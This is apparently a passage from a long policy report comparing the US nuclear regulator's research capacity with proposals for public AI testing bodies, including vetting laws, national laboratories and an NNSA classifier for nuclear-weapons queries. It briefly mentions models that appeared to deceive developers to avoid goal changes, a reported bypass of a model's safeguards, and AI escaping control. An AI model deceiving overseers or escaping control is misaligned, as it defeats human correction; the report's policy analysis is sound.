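The NRC has long known about this problem. Its *Role and Direction of Nuclear Regulatory Research* (2001) collects the views of 17 experts from industry, government, universities and public-interest groups. They worried that the laboratories' facilities were becoming obsolete, and that the NRC was accepting inadequate government equipment to stay independent. Most wanted the NRC to share more research with DOE and industry. One suggestion was that the NRC need not run this research itself, as long as it helped plan any programme whose results it would use. Whoever plans a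 test decides which accident to simulate and what to measure, so a regulator that sees only the finished data may not know what the experiment left out.

### What the NRC spends on research

The NRC's research budget peaked in 1981, when LOFT was still running. The table combines early figures from the National Academies with recent ones from the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*.

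| Fiscal year | Research budget | Rough value in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $52 million | $310 million |
| 1981 | $209 million | $750 million |
| 1986 (planned) | $108 million | $320 million |
| 2025 (spent) | $65 million | $65 million |
| 2026 (enacted) | $62 million | $60 million |
| 2027 (requested) | $51 million | $48 million |

The conversions use consumer prices and assume 3 per cent inflation after 2025. The recent figures cover only reactor research. Including work on waste, fuel storage and other materials would add at least $4 million in 2027. But the recent figures also include staff pay, while the early ones seem to consist almost entirely of contracts. Despite these differences, the budget has clearly fallen by about nine-tenths since its peak.

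Part of the fall is harmless, because LOFT, the most expensive item in the NRC's research for a decade, was finished and no longer needed funding. But the NRC also cancelled all its research on advanced reactors in the early 1980s, and companies are now asking it to license reactors of that kind. The decline began long before the current dispute. In 1986 a National Academies committee found that the research office had been losing competence over the previous decade, and that the loss seemed to have sped up after the office merged with another in 1981.

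The NRC has also become a minor customer of the laboratories. In 1986 its research budget was more than half of what DOE spent on civilian nuclear research. For 2027 the White House has requested $1.5 billion for DOE's nuclear energy office, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less* (2026). That is about thirty times the request for the NRC's reactor research, though the ratio is rough because the DOE office pays for more than research. Still, a laboratory manager deciding which specialists to hire now has much more reason to consider DOE's plans than the NRC's.

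Reactor owners have a reason to want the NRC's research budget kept small, because the agency recovers research costs mainly through annual charges to licensees. These and other licensee fees would cover $756 million of its $892 million budget in 2027. Several members of the 2001 panel thought taxpayers should pay for research on problems that might arise later, since the companies could reasonably object to funding work with no immediate use to them.

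### Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It directs the NRC to rewrite its regulations, to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and to decide within 12 months whether existing ones may keep running. It also calls for a fast route for designs that DOE or the Defense Department has already tested, in which the NRC is supposed to concentrate on new risks rather than those the two departments have dealt with. By July 2026 the NRC was working on more than 25 new rules as a result, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026).

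The White House also tightened its control over the NRC. A February 2025 order required the NRC to submit its rules for White House review, from which it had previously been exempt. Greenwald (2026), who heads the pro-nuclear Nuclear Innovation Alliance, objects that the reviewing office has no experience with nuclear rules. She adds that the public can no longer see the drafts sent to the commissioners or how they vote on them. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. Around then, a member of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, reportedly said he expected the NRC to "rubberstamp" designs that DOE had approved.

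The NRC announced a reorganisation on 4 February 2026. The Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research will remain a separate office and take over technical training and an apprenticeship programme. The NRC says it will keep the research programme "right-sized" and use related work that DOE pays for at the laboratories. The office could therefore have more staff but do less research of its own.

### Who has left

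The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Power* (28 September 2026) that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 employees between July 2024 and June 2026. Most of the loss came from voluntary retirements.

NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that 510 people had left the agency in 16 months and only 59 had joined (transcript of the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Those who left included senior executives and technical experts. Some employees had accepted a government-wide offer to resign with several months' pay. The NRC told senators in its *August Senate EPW Request* that it had opened the offer to all employees, including those in critical jobs.

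The NRC has been slow to replace them. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gave it the power to hire directly, pay more and award bonuses. GAO found that by July 2026 the NRC had paid $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people but had not used the other two powers. Officials attributed this to the reorganisation and to a workforce planning tool that was still unfinished after several delays.

The NRC was already shrinking before Trump returned to office. Its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2026* shows that staff positions fell 17.8 per cent over ten years, mostly before 2025. Some of the reduction made sense, because Congress had raised the agency's budget by two-thirds in the 2000s for a wave of new reactors that never came. The recent losses are harder to defend on those grounds, because applications are now increasing.

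The 2027 budget request would cut 196 full-time posts and leave 2,606. The NRC probably employs fewer people than that already. It had roughly 2,800 at the start of 2025, according to Greenwald's figures, and Crowell's figures imply a net loss of about 450 over the next 16 months. The immediate shortage is therefore due more to departures and slow hiring than to money.

By contrast, the request cuts reactor research by about 18 per cent in a single year and reduces its posts from 156 to 134. The NRC explains that the commissioners wanted less research on advanced reactors and more people on licensing. The work it plans to reduce includes computer modelling, instruments and controls, cyber security and very small reactors. The cut to modelling may matter most, because the NRC expects to review seven construction permits for advanced reactors in 2027. Some of these reactors don't use water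 as a coolant, and a computer code that engineers validated on boiling water will not necessarily work for molten salt.

### Reusing the Energy Department's tests

DOE can authorise some reactors itself, without an NRC licence. A company can build and run a prototype under DOE's supervision, then apply to the NRC for permission to sell electricity from a commercial version. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that in October 2026 the NRC issued a final rule that lets applicants reuse test data and safety analyses from DOE and Defense Department projects.

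This could give the NRC better data than it has had. For the AP600, the staff had only scaled-down rigs. Measurements from a working prototype with real fuel would avoid many of the scaling problems that made LOFT's results hard to interpret. And the NRC has always used other people's tests, including ones that vendors paid for.

But the rule covers analysis as well as measurements, and analysis involves judgement. Suppose DOE's reviewers conclude that a prototype doesn't need a strong containment building because it is small and sits in the Idaho desert. That conclusion might be wrong for a larger reactor near a town, even though the prototype's temperature readings would be just as useful there. Some of the nearly 140 people and organisations who commented on the rule pointed out that DOE and Defense Department projects can have different risk thresholds and containment requirements. Others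 worried that civilians would be unable to scrutinise classified data. The critics included the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had fought the AEC over emergency cooling, and the state of Oregon's energy department.

The NRC replied that the rule does not let it "forego an independent review" or hand its decisions to another agency. It also added a subsection confirming that applicants must meet the same safety requirements as before. This is a firmer commitment than the executive order's wording might have led critics to expect. It is less clear what the staff will do in practice when a deadline is approaching and they already have a DOE analysis. They are free to redo the analysis, but they need time, a suitable computer code and someone who knows which assumptions to doubt.

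Supporters included the Heritage Foundation and two reactor companies, Valar Atomics and Deep Fission. Both companies have projects in a DOE programme to test new reactors, so they stand to gain from the rule. They may still be right that the old process made applicants pay to prove the same thing twice.

### A narrower safeguards committee

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gives the commissioners a second expert opinion from outside their own staff. Executive Order 14300 directs the NRC to reduce the committee's people and functions to the legal minimum. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the NRC published a rule to do so on 17 November 2026, and it will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant adverse comments arrive by 17 December.

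The committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and would no longer routinely see applications to renew reactor licences. It would also lose the power to recommend a new rule and get an answer from the commissioners within 90 days. Its three-yearly reviews of the NRC's safety research would end, though the commissioners could still ask for one.

There is a decent case for much of this, since the committee has only nine members and most licence renewals concern familiar reactors. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, said the rule reflects the committee's mission. Longstreth and colleagues, who warn against overhauling the NRC too quickly, also want the committee to focus on new and high-risk questions.

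Ending the research reviews is harder to justify. A review every three years takes little time and doesn't delay any licences. It lets experts from outside the research office ask whether the NRC is studying the right problems, as the committee did with the AEC's research in the 1960s. If the commissioners have to request each review, they are least likely to want one just after cutting the research budget.

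### Faster reviews and their cause

Reformers can point to faster licensing. The NRC has renewed the licence of the H.B. Robinson plant in South Carolina in under a year, its fastest renewal ever. It also issued a construction permit to the reactor company TerraPower months ahead of schedule, the first in more than 40 years for a commercial reactor not cooled by water. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told the May hearing that the agency makes its safety decisions independently of DOE. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the committee, said changes Congress ordered in 2024 were allowing the NRC to do its licensing work with fewer people.

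Sheldon Whitehouse, the committee's senior Democrat, praised the same achievements but thought they undermined the case for bypassing the NRC. He quoted TerraPower's chief executive as saying the regulator had been a concern four or five years earlier but had begun to improve even then. If so, at least some improvement came before Executive Order 14300, from experienced staff who have since started to leave. Whitehouse also accused the White House and DOE of placing people inside the NRC who shape its priorities through an unofficial steering committee. He gave no detail about what this group had decided, so the charge is hard to assess.

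The reformers' historical argument is stronger than the AEC's record alone would suggest, because a regulator can be independent and still spend its effort badly. Longstreth and colleagues describe a 1994 survey, funded by nuclear utilities, in which 41 per cent of plant employees reported retribution for not doing what the NRC asked. The utilities had an interest in that result, but the NRC's own inspector general found in 1997 that strict enforcement was drawing attention to matters of little importance for safety.

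In *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, Stein argues that the NRC has never been fully independent of politicians. Presidents appoint its commissioners and approve its budget, and Congress can overrule its policies. He also shows that commissioners have used their independence to delay. From 2019 they took an average of 270 days to vote on staff proposals, although their own procedures allowed 18 to 60.

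Stein is right about elected politicians, but his point doesn't answer the worry about DOE. A president can appoint a commissioner who wants more reactors, but that commissioner still has to decide whether a particular reactor meets the rules. If the NRC adopts DOE's safety analysis without checking it, the department that wants the reactor built has in effect made that decision. Stein himself thinks it is crucial to protect the staff and the safeguards committee from interference. Greenwald, who also wants more reactors and a reformed NRC, says the public and foreign buyers trust the NRC's licences partly because it is separate from DOE.

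### Telling which side is right

The absence of accidents will show very little about whether regulation has weakened. If the *Reactor Safety Study* was right that a core melts about once in 20,000 reactor-years, the 95 power reactors that the NRC expects to oversee in 2027 would have about a 95 per cent chance of going ten years without a meltdown. If weaker regulation tripled the risk, the chance would still be about 87 per cent.

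The NRC's published safety evaluations should be more informative, especially for the first few reactors that DOE has already tested. If the reformers are right, the evaluations will show staff using DOE's measurements but running their own calculations, asking for more evidence where the commercial plant differs from the prototype, and sometimes reaching a different conclusion. If the critics are right, they will show staff mostly summarising and accepting DOE's analysis. Agreement alone wouldn't settle the matter, because DOE's analysis may be correct, so the important evidence is whether the NRC did enough work to have found a mistake.

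The NRC could test this directly by asking a laboratory that had no part in a project to recheck a random sample of the DOE analyses that NRC staff had accepted. If the laboratory kept finding errors that the staff had missed, the faster reviews would have been less reliable. If it found few, the critics would have to explain why the loss of senior people hadn't mattered.

Staffing records would also help if they showed which skills the NRC had lost as well as how many people. If fifty new graduates replaced fifty retiring engineers, the headcount would stay the same even if the graduates couldn't judge a new kind of fuel. GAO found that as of July 2026 the NRC had no measures of whether its new hiring powers were working. It would be useful to know whether the NRC has, for each advanced design under review, a suitable computer code and at least two people who can run it. The safeguards committee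 could ask about this in its next review of NRC research, if the commissioners request one.

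## The case that governments can build an AI counterpart

The NRC's research office is the best precedent for building public expertise about AI. Congress created it in 1974, about thirty years after the first reactor ran. By then Westinghouse and General Electric had been selling reactors for years and knew their own designs better than anyone in government. Between 1975 and 1981 Congress also more than doubled the NRC's research budget after inflation. If law and money gave the regulator access to that expertise, a legislature could provide both for a technology that companies invented, such as AI.

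The NRC had the advantage of being able to buy research from laboratories that the weapons programme had already built. But Finland developed a capable regulator around imported reactors, though with help from other governments' research. The United States has also set up public technical centres in fields that industry leads. In April 2013 the government gave notice that it wanted a federally funded research and development centre for cyber security, where private companies employ most of the specialists. It awarded the contract to MITRE, a non-profit company, 17 months later, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. This shows that a government can set up such a centre fairly quickly, but not that the centre will do good work.

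AI models may also be easier to test than reactors. LOFT took more than a decade to produce its first important result, and it was only a small stand-in for a commercial reactor. Someone with a copy of an AI model has the full-sized product and can make it fail thousands of times without damaging it. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that training an industry-scale model can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while a programme of testing existing models needs millions of dollars of computing a year. If so, governments mainly lack people, money and a right to see the models.

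### A national AI laboratory

The Federation, a policy research group, wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a National AI Laboratory as a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). A university or non-profit contractor would run it and hire researchers, software developers and people who can operate large computers.

The main reason for using a contractor is that it can offer higher salaries than the civil service. The Federation of American Scientists says that new PhDs joining AI companies often earn twice the maximum the government can pay nearly all of its employees, and that senior researchers earn five times that maximum or more. The Federation also hopes that the freedom to publish would attract researchers, since some already leave companies to work at universities for much less pay.

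It proposes two sizes, a prototype and a full laboratory. The prototype would have a few dozen staff and might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million, roughly twice what Congress gave the NRC for reactor research in 2026. That is about $186,000 per employee, which also has to cover buildings and computers. The civil service pay cap was about $195,000 in 2025, so a laboratory with this budget could match industry salaries for a few people at most.

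Commerce could set up the laboratory under existing procurement rules, though Congress would have to keep funding it. The department would need to show that no existing body meets the need and that the government has enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work. The Federation expects CAISSI to provide that expertise, but the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI receives only $10 million a year and has no permanent head. If CAISSI couldn't judge the laboratory's work, that would be a serious problem, as the NRC's reliance on its own staff in the AP600 review suggests.

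The laboratory would mostly supply judgement. It could also produce some data by training small models and studying how they behave, much as Idaho's engineers learned from Semiscale. But the proposal wouldn't oblige a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so access would still depend on agreements.

### Using research centres that already exist

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs national security agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. If a model meets a secret threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the first outside customers get it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold and decides which models meet it.

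The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process could catch the NSA's mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint existing federally funded research and development centres as assessors, including those run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon. These centres already have technical staff, secure facilities and funding from the department. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' fees. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

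This is probably the fastest way to get a second opinion. However, the order covers only cyber capabilities, and developers can refuse to take part. The Federation also says, in its own proposal for a national laboratory, that the Carnegie Mellon institute concentrates on defence and doesn't do the comprehensive evaluation of frontier models that Commerce needs. The institute might still suit a narrow cyber test well.

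A further difficulty is that the assessors, though independent of the developers, would work for the Defense Department, a large AI customer that buys from several developers and has had a public fight with one. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reports that the department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each in 2025. In early 2026 it declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop its limits on some military uses.

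### Mandatory vetting before release

Congress could instead require developers to submit their most capable models for review before release. Sexton (2026) argues for this in *Check Before Launch*, written for the centre-left think tank Third Way. He says voluntary testing is inadequate because a company can stop cooperating whenever it likes.

Mandatory vetting is the proposal closest to nuclear licensing. A government reviewer with power over a model's release would have the same leverage over developers that the AEC's staff had over applicants. The reviewer could demand test results, training records and a version of the model without its safeguards. Vetting would give the government data and access, but the quality of its judgement would depend on who did the reviewing.

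Sexton considers two possible reviewers, one of which is CAISSI. He says its budget was $15 million, a higher figure than the Associated Press gives. He wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year, many times the Federation's estimate of computing costs. CAISSI's staff could also consult intelligence agencies about classified threats.

The alternative is private auditors, licensed by the government and paid by the developers they check. Sexton concedes that they might become rubber stamps and would have a harder time getting access to classified information. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would use such auditors. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But Sexton points out that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide whether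 to block a model before it is released.

The government can already block a model in some circumstances. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that effectively suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, after another company reported a way around the model's safeguards. It later lifted the restrictions without explanation. CAISSI, then called CAISI, had apparently tested the model days before the directive, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its part in the decision as peripheral, rather like that of the AEC's laboratories in 1971. More funding wouldn't necessarily make officials listen to CAISSI.

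Political control could also affect who works there. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that he had given up shares in Anthropic to take the job, and that officials worried about his ties to the company. Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, so a government that rejects them for that reason will have few experts to choose from.

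### A single project under government control

The most drastic option is a US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. This would put the government in roughly the position it held with reactors in 1946. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how to make such a project safer, but takes no position on whether the government should pursue one.

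The project would have all the data and access it needed, because it would own the models. It would need enough computing power to train them, presumably at public expense, and most of its specialists would have to come from today's developers. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and compel companies to accept national defence contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government might use it to buy up so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that people dispute whether the government could do this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

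Owning the technology wouldn't guarantee good judgement, and several of her safeguards address problems the AEC had. Congress would create a board of technical experts with power to stop the project from training a new model. The team estimating risks would be separate from the people managing them. Staff would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability.

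Employees with a safety objection could have a representative argue it without naming them, and managers would have to resolve the objection as well as record it. Rosen and Colmar could have used such a procedure in 1971. But the project would exist to build AGI, so its internal critics would still face strong pressure to let the work continue.

### The Energy Department's laboratories

The United States already has some of what a public AI laboratory would need. Poneman, in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, argues that companies control too much of AI for a new Manhattan Project to make sense, but that the institutions left by the original could still help. He was deputy energy secretary from 2009 to 2014, so he knows the department's laboratories well and may favour them.

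He lists three of the world's fastest supercomputers, the people who built them, and nearly 80 years of experience protecting nuclear secrets. The laboratories also know how to work with rival companies. In Idaho, scientists help competing reactor developers under confidentiality agreements, with separate teams for different projects. AI developers would want similar protection before letting a laboratory examine their unreleased models.

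Contractors would employ the staff, and Congress would pay for most of the work through DOE's budget. The laboratories would still need agreements or a law to obtain models. Poneman favours comprehensive AI legislation and cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as an example. He also warns that DOE has traditionally developed supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD planned to release new AI chips every year.

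The laboratories' greatest advantage is that they know things the developers don't, especially about nuclear weapons. This knowledge has already helped one developer.

### Detecting questions about nuclear weapons

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that looks after the country's nuclear warheads, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. Much of what makes an answer about nuclear weapons dangerous is secret, so Anthropic could not easily judge the answers alone. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA experts tried to get the models to reveal dangerous information in a top-secret computing environment. They tested Claude 3 Sonnet first, then its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

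After about a year, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a tool to detect dangerous conversations. According to Anthropic, NNSA compiled a list of signs that distinguish an interest in building weapons from ordinary questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and wrote it in a form that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see. The staff used the list to make a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels emails.

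The partners then had to check the classifier, but NNSA couldn't show Anthropic classified information, and Anthropic didn't want to show NNSA its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used examples from NNSA to generate artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the test.

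The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the prompts must therefore have been harmful. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, which is too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 3 or 4 per cent. Such a rate could matter a great deal in ordinary use, where nearly all conversations about nuclear subjects are innocent. Even a 1 per cent rate would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations.

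When Anthropic applied the classifier to a portion of real conversations, it wrongly flagged people who were only discussing news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East. A second system that summarised several flagged conversations together identified them as harmless. Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught prompts from the company's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic gives no detection rate for real conversations, which would be hard to measure because nobody knows how many dangerous ones the classifier missed.

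Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the project "security theater". She argues that if Claude never learned any nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Her objection is reasonable, though a model might still help by explaining and combining public information. NNSA is well placed to know whether Claude did this, but outsiders can't check because the tests were secret.

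The project shows what a government can contribute when it knows more than the developer. NNSA judged which questions were dangerous, which no other company could have done for Anthropic. But Anthropic controlled the model and the users' conversations, and NNSA could check the classifier only on artificial examples. Few other subjects are like nuclear weapons, where the government has kept much of the knowledge secret for eighty years.

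The work also depended on good relations between the company and the president. In early 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Salem quotes an NNSA spokesperson saying DOE was reviewing all its contracts with the company. The break was only partial, and by October Anthropic was contributing to DOE's largest AI programme, the Genesis Mission.

### The Genesis Mission

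President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. The mission is meant to connect the government's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data with AI, and to double the productivity of American research within ten years. It had 297 projects in the first year, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Most of this work uses AI for science rather than checking whether AI is safe, but it could still give government scientists useful experience with frontier models.

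Most of the leading American developers are partners. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, as well as the chip makers Nvidia and AMD. Meta was not among the original signatories. Anthropic offered Claude and a team of its engineers, and said the partnership could affect work at all seventeen national laboratories. OpenAI had already agreed in January 2025 to provide its models to about 15,000 scientists at the laboratories, including some working on nuclear security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*.

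The companies also help pay for the programme. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that eleven of them pledged AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. By November the industry total was $2.5 billion, compared with more than $5 billion from about 15 federal agencies, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a $1.2 billion request for DOE's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft offered about $468 million for work related to Genesis.

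The AEC once subsidised the reactor companies, whereas AI companies are offering their products to the government. The laboratories get powerful tools they might not otherwise afford, but they come to rely on firms whose models they might have to test. A laboratory director whose scientists use donated computing every day has a reason to avoid a dispute with the donor.

### Promoters as testers

This arrangement would resemble the one the AEC's critics objected to, because DOE would be promoting AI through Genesis while its laboratories tested AI for a regulator. The same laboratories advise the NRC on reactors, and one Genesis project, Prometheus, combines the two technologies. Idaho National Laboratory and Nvidia plan to use AI to design, license and run reactors, according to ExecutiveGov's *INL, NVIDIA Partner to Advance AI-Driven Nuclear Deployment*. They want to deploy reactors at least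 twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half. Oak Ridge, Argonne and Sandia are also taking part, along with more than 20 industry partners, according to HiddenLayer (2026), a security company and one of those partners.

So the NRC might ask an Idaho scientist to check a reactor that colleagues had helped design with AI. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that governments are already weakening nuclear safety rules to serve the AI industry, and its concerns include the use of generative AI to speed up licensing. AI could help a regulator find errors in a long application, but if the applicant and the regulator used the same model, both might miss the same error. Shared computer codes posed this risk in the AP600 review.

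Moving the work out of DOE wouldn't remove the conflict. The Federation's proposed laboratory at Commerce would look for security risks in American models while helping to promote their export. It is hard to find a department with the necessary money and expertise that doesn't want American AI to succeed.

Separating the roles by law, as Congress did in 1974, would be better. An AI regulator could have its own research budget, choose its own tests, hire whichever laboratory suited the job and refuse to use any team that worked with the developer in question. Refusing would be harder than it is for the NRC if every national laboratory had partnerships with the main developers, which is a good reason to keep at least one laboratory, or a new FFRDC, out of such partnerships.

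Congress could also require the regulator to publish its experts' findings, with secret details removed, as it did with the AEC's safeguards committee in 1957. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments of models. A legal requirement to publish would have made that harder.

Finally, developers could pay for the work through a compulsory fee, as nuclear companies do in Finland, instead of donating computing credits that they can withdraw.

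## The case that AI cannot follow the nuclear route

Proposals for a national AI laboratory or mandatory testing assume that a government with enough money and legal power could learn to judge frontier models roughly as the NRC judges reactors. Sceptics doubt this for several reasons. Most think governments would be bad at the job, though some worry more about how governments would use the power.

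### Private origin and private money

Governments helped to create AI. From the 1960s the US Defense Department's research agency paid for much of the work at the university laboratories where the field developed, and Canadian public money supported research on neural networks when few companies were interested. But companies trained the models that worry regulators today, and they employ most of the people who know how to train them. When the first chatbots built on such models went on sale, no government had anything like the Idaho reactor test site.

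Large AI developers spend far more than CAISSI does. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill that would license private auditors, defines a "very large frontier developer" as a company that, over three years, takes in more than $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion on developing AI. A company that just met the spending threshold would average about $3.3 billion a year, some 330 times what CAISSI receives and more than double the White House's 2027 request for DOE's entire nuclear energy office.

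A regulator doesn't have to spend as much as developers do, because testing a model costs far less than training one. The NRC likewise regulates commercial power stations without ever having built one. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, argues that a testing centre with $100 million a year would be short of experts and secure facilities rather than computing power. She thinks it would have to hire people who had worked for developers, so it would need rules on conflicts of interest and on how soon staff could return to those companies.

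Public scientists also have more open information to work with than their predecessors had in 1950, when much of what was known about reactors was secret. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a former under secretary for science at DOE, points out that the basic methods of AI are in the open literature and that anyone can download fairly capable models. He concludes that no single government can control the technology, but this openness also lets government scientists learn a good deal about AI without a developer's permission. They can learn less about the newest models, because companies publish less about those.

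### Pace

More than eleven years passed between LOFT's final design and its first large-break test with a nuclear core. Sexton, who favours mandatory vetting, concedes that developers release frontier models every few months, while an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. If five developers each released a model every four months, a new one would appear about every three and a half weeks, and the best model would rarely stay the best for long. By the time a test programme as slow as LOFT produced results, the model it tested would have been out of use for a decade.

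Rules can go out of date just as fast. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released a new kind of model, o1, which did better at mathematics and programming largely because it spent longer working on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at those tasks but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model by the same number of operations, and officials could raise the number but not lower it.

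Much of LOFT's delay came from building the reactor and finding the money, whereas a tester with a copy of an AI model can start the same day. Good public research also outlasts the product that prompted it. Westinghouse submitted the AP600 seven years after LOFT's last test, and the NRC could still use what it had learned from LOFT about its computer codes. The AI equivalent would be research on testing itself, such as how to find an ability that a model doesn't show in ordinary use. Such methods might become outdated faster than LOFT's results, because training techniques change over time, unlike the behavior of steam.

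Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. A law could apply to any firm that spends above a set amount on AI research each year, and could cover how the firm protects its secrets and guards against sabotage by its own staff. They count only five to ten such firms in the United States. A company's procedures probably change more slowly than its models, so an official who learned how one developer worked could use that knowledge for several releases.

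Legislators have dealt with slow reviewers mainly by setting deadlines. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a November 2026 bill that would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. OpenAI's proposal contains a similar rule, and Khan objects that the rule would bind developers least when the testers were most overworked. She would prefer a limited extension. The AEC faced the same choice when its research ran late, and let the plants go ahead.

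### Predicting what a model will do

Engineers can use published physics to calculate much of what happens in a reactor accident, including the decay heat and the minimum amount of water needed to remove it.

AI researchers have a rough counterpart in scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's average error in guessing the next word of a text falls as its developer uses more computing power. In a typical scaling law, the error is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computing, so ten times as much computing cuts the error by about 11 per cent. But the formula does not predict whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent, or whether it would obey an instruction to stop.

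Without a theory, testers have to rely on samples. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain kind of request with probability p, and testers try n such requests. The chance that they see no harmful answers is

(1 − p)^n

If a model gives harmful answers to a fraction p of requests, the chance that testers see none in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the testers could therefore be fairly confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. If the public then made a million similar requests, the model could still give up to 1,000 harmful answers. Even this weak guarantee holds only if the test requests resemble the real ones, and people trying to misuse a model will look for requests that the testers didn't think of.

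It is also unclear what testers should measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe early experiments in which models appeared to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but researchers dispute whether models would do this in ordinary use. Khan says there is no agreed way to measure a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons, let alone the risk that people lose control of it.

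This seems to be the most serious of the technical objections, but reactor physics was less complete than it implies. Decay heat was easy to predict, but the codes failed to predict some of what happened in Semiscale and LOFT, and regulators learned this from public experiments. Koonin thinks the opacity of AI models is probably not permanent. He wants public money for interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model has learned and how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions. His reasoning is close to the original argument for LOFT, since the results would benefit everyone and companies will pay for too little of the research.

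Interpretability research may not succeed. Until it does, developers can't prove that their models are safe either, and a private auditor would have the same difficulty as a government one. The lack of a theory is a reason to distrust anyone's approval of a model, but it isn't a reason to prefer private testers to public ones.

### One use against many

A commercial reactor makes heat to generate electricity, and Westinghouse could analyse the AP600 against a standard list of accidents. A general-purpose model can write software, advise on chemistry or operate other programs, and people will use it in ways the developer never planned. Koonin therefore doubts that a compulsory safety test before release would work.

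One solution is to make the list short. The FRONTIER Act covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon in a way that public sources could not, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Khan agrees that a narrow remit is easier to administer, though it leaves privacy, discrimination and fraud to others.

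The list of reactor accidents was also less complete than it looked, as regulators found at Three Mile Island.

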